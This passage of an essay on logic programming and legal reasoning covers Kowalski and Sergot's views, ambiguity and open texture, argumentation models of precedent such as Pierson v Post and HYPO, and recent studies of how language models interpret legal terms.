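One of the three faults was the situation in the Kraft case. Morris had not known about the other two. In both of these, a copyright owner who has already granted somebody else an exclusive licence sells goods in Canada, and the licensee cannot sue for infringement. In the first, the owner buys the goods from a foreign manufacturer. The second covers goods made anywhere.

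Morris suspected a programming error in the last search. His count of 8,280 cases also appears to be wrong, since his own formula gives 1,754 cases for seven roles and two places, and 8,280 for eight roles. At the speed of the earlier searches, even 8,280 cases should have taken less than an hour.

The experiment shows that a program can find unexpected examples of a known kind of fault, but not that a drafter could have found the original fault in advance. Morris decided what to include by working backwards from that fault, and he took many of the rules from a judge's reasons in the Kraft case, which came after the Act was written. The two new faults also come from a model that does not cover all of the law. For example, an owner who competes with an exclusive licensee may be breaking their contract, and the model leaves out contract claims, so the licensee may have a remedy. Kowalski and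 Sergot's doubt about the value of such methods to drafters still seems reasonable on this evidence.

### Systems in use

Use in routine administration has gone further. Morris reports that several governments use Oracle Policy Automation, a commercial system for applying written rules. Britain uses it to process applications for legal aid, the United States for health insurance and New Zealand for child benefits. These examples support Kowalski and Sergot's choice of routine administration as a promising use and are hard to reconcile with Leith's view that such systems go unused.

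Most of these systems interview the applicant on a website, so Leith might still call them lists of boxes to tick. Such a list can be valuable when the rules are complicated and the applicant would otherwise have to work through them alone. Its value also depends on how often the answers are right, and Morris gives no figures for this. The first government advisory systems were difficult to build. Ennals wrote that none had been "entirely straightforward" and blamed improvised methods and the lack of a clear strategy.

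Morris also describes Rules as Code, an international movement which proposes that governments draft legislation in ordinary language and in code at the same time. A similar suggestion came out of the group's 1984 meeting with Home Office officials. Drafting both together would let drafters correct a model before anyone relied on it, but it could also make the model harder to distinguish from the law. Morris discusses a similar problem with contracts. If two parties agree that the coded version is the main record of what they intended, a court can no longer treat the code as just one reading of the contract. He asks whether judges would then have to learn to read code, and whether a lawyer who relied on a programmer's mistaken explanation of it would be liable for negligence.

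## Handling ambiguous and vague provisions

Kowalski and Sergot distinguish ambiguous provisions from vague ones. An ambiguous provision has two or more readings, usually because of a drafting slip. A vague provision relies on a concept the statute leaves undefined, such as "good character", usually because the legislature wants officials and courts to settle it case by case. Drafters try to remove ambiguity, but Kowalski and Sergot consider vagueness essential to law.

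Legal theorists would more likely speak of open texture. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who took the term from Friedrich Waismann, wrote of "a core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of debatable cases" (quoted in Bench-Capon and Visser, *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a family car, but people can argue about an ambulance. Hart's idea is wider than Kowalski and Sergot's vagueness because it includes words that the drafter thought were precise. "Father" seems clear until a court has to deal with a child conceived with donated sperm. The 1990 article uses the phrase "open texture" only in the title of a paper it cites, by Trevor Bench-Capon and Sergot.

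### Two readings of one sentence

Kowalski and Sergot illustrate ambiguity with a condition of the form "A or B and C". Suppose a home repair grant is open to anyone who "is disabled or is over 70 and lives alone". Joan is disabled and lives with her sister. The answer depends on where the reader puts the brackets:

> (disabled or over 70) and lives alone: Joan does not qualify
> disabled or (over 70 and lives alone): Joan qualifies

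Joan's age makes no difference. The two readings disagree only about people who are disabled and do not live alone, so an official could process many claims before meeting one that exposed the ambiguity.

A first-generation system, in Kowalski and Sergot's terms, has to adopt one reading of a provision. A second-generation system can reason with both readings, but the number of possible models grows quickly. If ten provisions have two readings each, there are 1,024 models of the whole statute. Most of them would be nearly identical, so storing them all would be wasteful.

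One way to avoid this is assumption-based truth maintenance, which Johan de Kleer published in 1986. The program stores each rule once, treats the choice of a reading as an assumption, and records the assumptions behind each conclusion. For Joan, it would record that she qualifies if the second reading is right. If the other nine ambiguous provisions do not affect her claim, this one entry covers 512 of the 1,024 models. The program also records which assumptions cannot hold together, so that it never relies on both readings of a provision at once.

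The other way is for the program to reason about the rules themselves, treating sets of rules as data and checking whether a conclusion follows from a set that contains a particular reading. The group had suggested much the same for counterfactual conditions. The program then needs to build only the combinations relevant to the question. It could also apply principles of interpretation, such as a rule that the same phrase has the same structure throughout an Act. If all ten provisions shared one ambiguous phrase, this principle would reduce the 1,024 models to two.

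### Noticing an ambiguity

Kowalski and Sergot think a more fundamental problem is that somebody has to notice an ambiguity before the program can store the different readings, and some ambiguities exist only once a lawyer argues for them. This is another reason to discount the group's 1986 report that it found fewer ambiguities than expected, since nobody on the project had a client who needed a different reading.

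Sergot and colleagues hoped that writing a statute in logical form would help to identify unintended ambiguity. It should help with "A or B and C", because the writer has to put the brackets somewhere. However, the notation can hide other ambiguities. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Introducing the Logic and Law Corner*, point out that drafters often use "if" loosely, sometimes to introduce one way of qualifying and sometimes to introduce the only way. Both meanings produce the same rule in a logic program. Negation as failure then treats the listed ways of qualifying as the only ones, so the program applies the second meaning, although the programmer may never have considered the question.

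*Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* concludes that the user must be able to supply new interpretations, because a fully automatic system could defend only those that its programmers had anticipated.

### Concepts left undefined

The simplest way to handle vague conditions is to leave them in the answer. The program assumes for the moment that each one holds, works through the rest of the rules, and lists its assumptions at the end. In Kowalski and Sergot's example, it concludes that Mary may naturalise if she is of good character and meets the other conditions left open. The group had described the same method in 1986.

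An answer of this kind shows the user what remains to be decided. The alternative is to ask the user. Bench-Capon, in *Open Texture and Argumentation*, imagines a welfare payment for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". The program prompts the user to say whether Peter's house is hard to heat, the user types "yes", and the program concludes that Peter is entitled to the payment. The user has answered the only difficult question, perhaps without knowing what the courts had said about it. Bench-Capon and Visser add that the nationality program does not distinguish conditions that need this sort of judgement from conditions such as a person's age. Mary's conditional answer is more honest, but it helps her little if the only doubt is about her character.

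Legislatures have good reasons to leave such concepts open. A vague term can cover circumstances nobody foresaw, and many people believe it lets politicians who disagree pass a law and postpone the argument. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the second idea on four online public discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Proposals they scored as more ambiguous did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. Members of the public were voting on short statements, so politicians bargaining over a bill might behave differently. The finding doesn't bear on whether vague terms help a law adapt, which seems the better reason to call vagueness essential.

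### Rules drawn from past cases

Kowalski and Sergot propose adding rules drawn from past cases, which would let a program draw some conclusions about a vague concept. These rules may conflict, and people will have to revise them as courts decide new cases. The proposal builds on Bench-Capon and Sergot's 1988 paper.

According to Bench-Capon, he and Sergot first rejected two popular alternatives. One was to replace the vague concept with a precise one, for example by calling a house hard to heat if its heating bills exceed a certain amount, but a court might not accept that test. The other was to use fuzzy logic or probabilities, so that a house might be hard to heat to degree 0.7. They saw no sensible way to choose the numbers and thought the precision "spurious".

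They proposed that the program should hold reasons for and against applying the concept. Suppose one tribunal has decided that any home with an occupant over 80 is hard to heat, and another that a well-insulated modern flat is not. An 83-year-old in such a flat falls under both rules. In ordinary logic this would be a contradiction, but the program presents two arguments and the user chooses between them. If a tribunal later decides that age matters more, somebody adds an exception to the second rule.

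About eighteen months before Leith's attack appeared, Bench-Capon and Sergot had thus accepted that law is adversarial. They wanted the program eventually to choose the better argument itself, but it would need to represent what makes an argument persuasive, a question they left open.

Precedents are also hard to turn into rules without losing something. According to Bench-Capon and Prakken, this is because a new case rarely matches an old one exactly, and because people can state the old decision at several levels of generality. For example, in *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it. The majority decided for Pierson because possession of a wild animal required physically seizing it, and they thought any weaker test would be too unclear.

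Suppose a fisherman has almost closed his net when a rival takes the fish. The rule "chasing a fox does not make it yours" does not cover this case. The rule "a wild animal belongs to nobody until someone seizes it" favours the rival. But a nearly closed net is easier to recognise than a chase, so the majority's concern about clarity has less force here. A rule that records only the conditions and the result omits that concern.

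HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, reasons directly from cases. It covers American trade secrets law and compares cases along "dimensions", such as how many people knew the secret. Suppose a company won its case after telling ten outsiders. This precedent supports a company that told six at least as strongly, but gives much less support to one that told forty. A rule with a limit of ten would also favour the company that told six, but it would create a cut-off that no court had set. HYPO cites a precedent for one side, looks for differences or a counterexample for the other, and then lets the first side reply.

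HYPO still depends on people to decide which features of a case matter. Bench-Capon and Visser argue that these features work much like the conditions of a rule, and that a past case gives a reason for a decision much as a rule does. The loss is therefore greatest when the program treats a precedent as a complete and binding rule. It is much smaller when the program keeps the facts and the judges' explanation, and treats the precedent as a reason that other reasons can outweigh.

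### Models of legal argument

Researchers built several kinds of second-generation system, mostly outside Imperial College. Bench-Capon recalls that after the open-texture paper, people using logic programming in law mainly went back to modelling legislation. Others worked on the conflicts. Bench-Capon and Visser describe a 1993 system by Poulin and colleagues that stores several interpretations of a concept and chooses between them using principles of legal interpretation. Henry Prakken formalised older legal principles for resolving conflicts between rules, such as preferring the more specific rule, the more recent one or the one from the higher authority. These principles can themselves conflict, since a local by-law may be more specific than a national statute but has less authority.

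Phan Minh Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, published in the 1990s, gave this work a common mathematical basis. It represents only which arguments attack which, not what they are about. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every outside attacker. In *Pierson v Post*, the argument for Pierson and the argument for Post attack each other, so each forms an admissible set on its own, and the theory alone does not determine which side should win.

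Bench-Capon added values to break such ties. The argument for Pierson promotes clarity in the law, and the argument for Post promotes fox hunting, which a dissenting judge considered socially useful. An attack on an argument fails if the audience prefers that argument's value to the attacking argument's value. For a judge who puts clarity first, Pierson's argument defeats Post's, but Post's cannot defeat Pierson's. In a later version by Sanjay Modgil, the preference can also be argued over, and a program can use the decision in *Pierson v Post* as a reason for putting clarity first.

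A fixed ranking of values does not fit all case law. In American cases about searching cars without a warrant, courts sometimes favour privacy and sometimes law enforcement. Researchers have proposed minimum thresholds for each value, trade-offs between two values, and a single judgement of all the values together. Bench-Capon concludes that the question he and Sergot asked "remains unanswered" after 25 years. The models clarify the choice a judge faces, but somebody must still supply the arguments and the preferences. Kowalski and Francesca Toni contributed to this research with a 1996 paper on abstract argumentation. It had little early influence, since only three of the 47 citations that Bench-Capon found in 2011 dated from before 2001.

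### Stamper on meaning

Ronald Stamper, whose LEGOL project had led to Sergot's first work on law, doubted that better reasoning with rules would solve the main problem. Stamper (1991) argued in *The Role of Semantics in Legal Expert Systems and Legal Reasoning*, published in the same journal as Kowalski and Sergot's paper, that the hard part of legal work is meaning. When an official applies the rules to the facts, a claimant who dislikes the result may check the official's logic, but he mainly needs a lawyer who can find a more favourable reading. Stamper therefore proposed calling programs that only make deductions "bureaucratic expert systems".

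Stamper took his main example from the 1986 nationality rules. If a rule contains the condition "x is born in the U.K.", the program cannot use the fact "Matthew was born in the United Kingdom". It treats the whole phrase as one symbol, which he called a "fat predicate", and does not interpret the words inside it. He compared the programmer to Humpty Dumpty, who makes words mean whatever he chooses. Two programmers working on different statutes will probably choose different phrases for the same concept, so nobody can simply merge their rules.

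Stamper admitted that a program can avoid the first difficulty by asking for facts in its own wording. The difficulty of merging rules is more serious when modelling a large body of law. His alternative was a formal language called Norma, which records the person or institution responsible for every fact and rule. This would be useful in a second-generation system, because a judge would want to know whose reading each conclusion depended on. But Norma was unfinished, and recording who decides the meaning of "good character" does not supply a program with that meaning.

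Stamper does not answer Kowalski and Sergot by name. He discusses the 1986 article at length, and in a footnote he welcomes the adoption of one of his strategies by "Bob Kowalski's team", but he does not cite the 1990 paper. His argument is also older than theirs. His 1991 paper grew out of a talk he gave in Bologna in May 1989, and his 1988 conference paper has the same title.

Kowalski and Sergot also agreed with Stamper on a good deal. Stamper accepted deductive systems for routine administration, and Kowalski and Sergot left the choice of meaning to people. Stamper wrote that creative reasoning about meaning and responsibility "cannot be mechanised". Kowalski and Sergot thought that no program would truly understand legal language in the foreseeable future, or perhaps ever.

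### What language models can do

Language models have removed the obstacle in Stamper's example. They accept Matthew's place of birth in almost any wording, and they can apply an undefined term without a hand-written rule. In an American insurance case about an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Researchers have no agreed test of true understanding, but they can test whether models apply undefined terms as people do and whether they detect ambiguity.

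Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 short stories about insurance claims. Each claim depended on the meaning of a term in the policy, and about 30 people had judged each story in an earlier study. The researchers asked every question in nine ways, such as "is John covered?" and "do you disagree that John is not covered?" Models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and story.

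This is a hard test, because double negatives confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 stories. On the plainest version, its output predicted the majority view among people 83% of the time, after the researchers had used the human answers to set the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one of GPT-4's odd errors, a sculptor's bath cracks and leaks paint, and her policy covers the "escape of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

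GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other models were small. *Speaking of Language (2026)* reports that the best commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, but still give some implausible answers. A yes-or-no answer also hides the model's choice of reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs (2026)* points out that "landscaping" can mean improving how land looks, maintaining it or altering it more generally. Like the user of a first-generation system, a judge who receives one confident definition may not learn that there are others.

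Other researchers use language models to draw interpretations from cases, which Bench-Capon and Sergot had wanted to do with rules. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs (2025)*, a model extracts judges' reasons for deciding whether a vague concept applied, such as whether a place was a "dwelling", and then writes a general interpretation. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents (2025)* explains that the method first searches for judgments containing the exact term and discards those without detailed reasons. This could save much work, but the model still has to choose how general to make the interpretation, which was the difficulty with *Pierson v Post*.

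The evidence on noticing ambiguity is mixed. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech, ranging from vague to precise. For each policy, 30 people, balanced between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged how it applied to 20 real campus disputes. Each dispute's score is 4p(1 − p), where p is the average judgement that the policy allows the speech. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. If 24 people say yes and six say no, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. The policy's score is the average over all 20 disputes.

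The researchers then used a language model to simulate 30 invented people judging the same disputes. The resulting ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Prompting a language model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much less well. On a second set of policies, which the researchers had designed so that apparent and actual ambiguity differed, the direct ratings were almost the reverse of the intended order.

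These results fit Joan's case, since an ambiguity may go unnoticed until someone applies the provision to facts that reveal it. Vernie and Grabmair's method of comparing translations also works by finding such facts. By contrast, *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law (2026)* describes asking a model to list every ambiguity in a Greek law under four headings, including vague terms and contradictory clauses. None of the headings fits a sentence like "A or B and C", and the model receives only the first 15,000 characters of the law.

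Direct ratings can be useful when the instructions are specific. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, in which a model scored the clarity of prediction-market contracts against a checklist made for the purpose. In a pair of contracts where only one later led to a dispute, that one would have the worse score about 75% of the time. This is better evidence than agreement with survey participants, because the disputes were real.

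Kowalski and Sergot were therefore too pessimistic if "understanding" means handling legal language well enough to be useful. Language models can already suggest readings that a programmer missed, which helps with the problem Kowalski and Sergot considered most fundamental. The studies give less reason to trust a model's predictions of which reading people would accept, though newer models may do better. Even perfect predictions would not settle what "good character" means in Mary's case, because Parliament left that decision to the Secretary of State.
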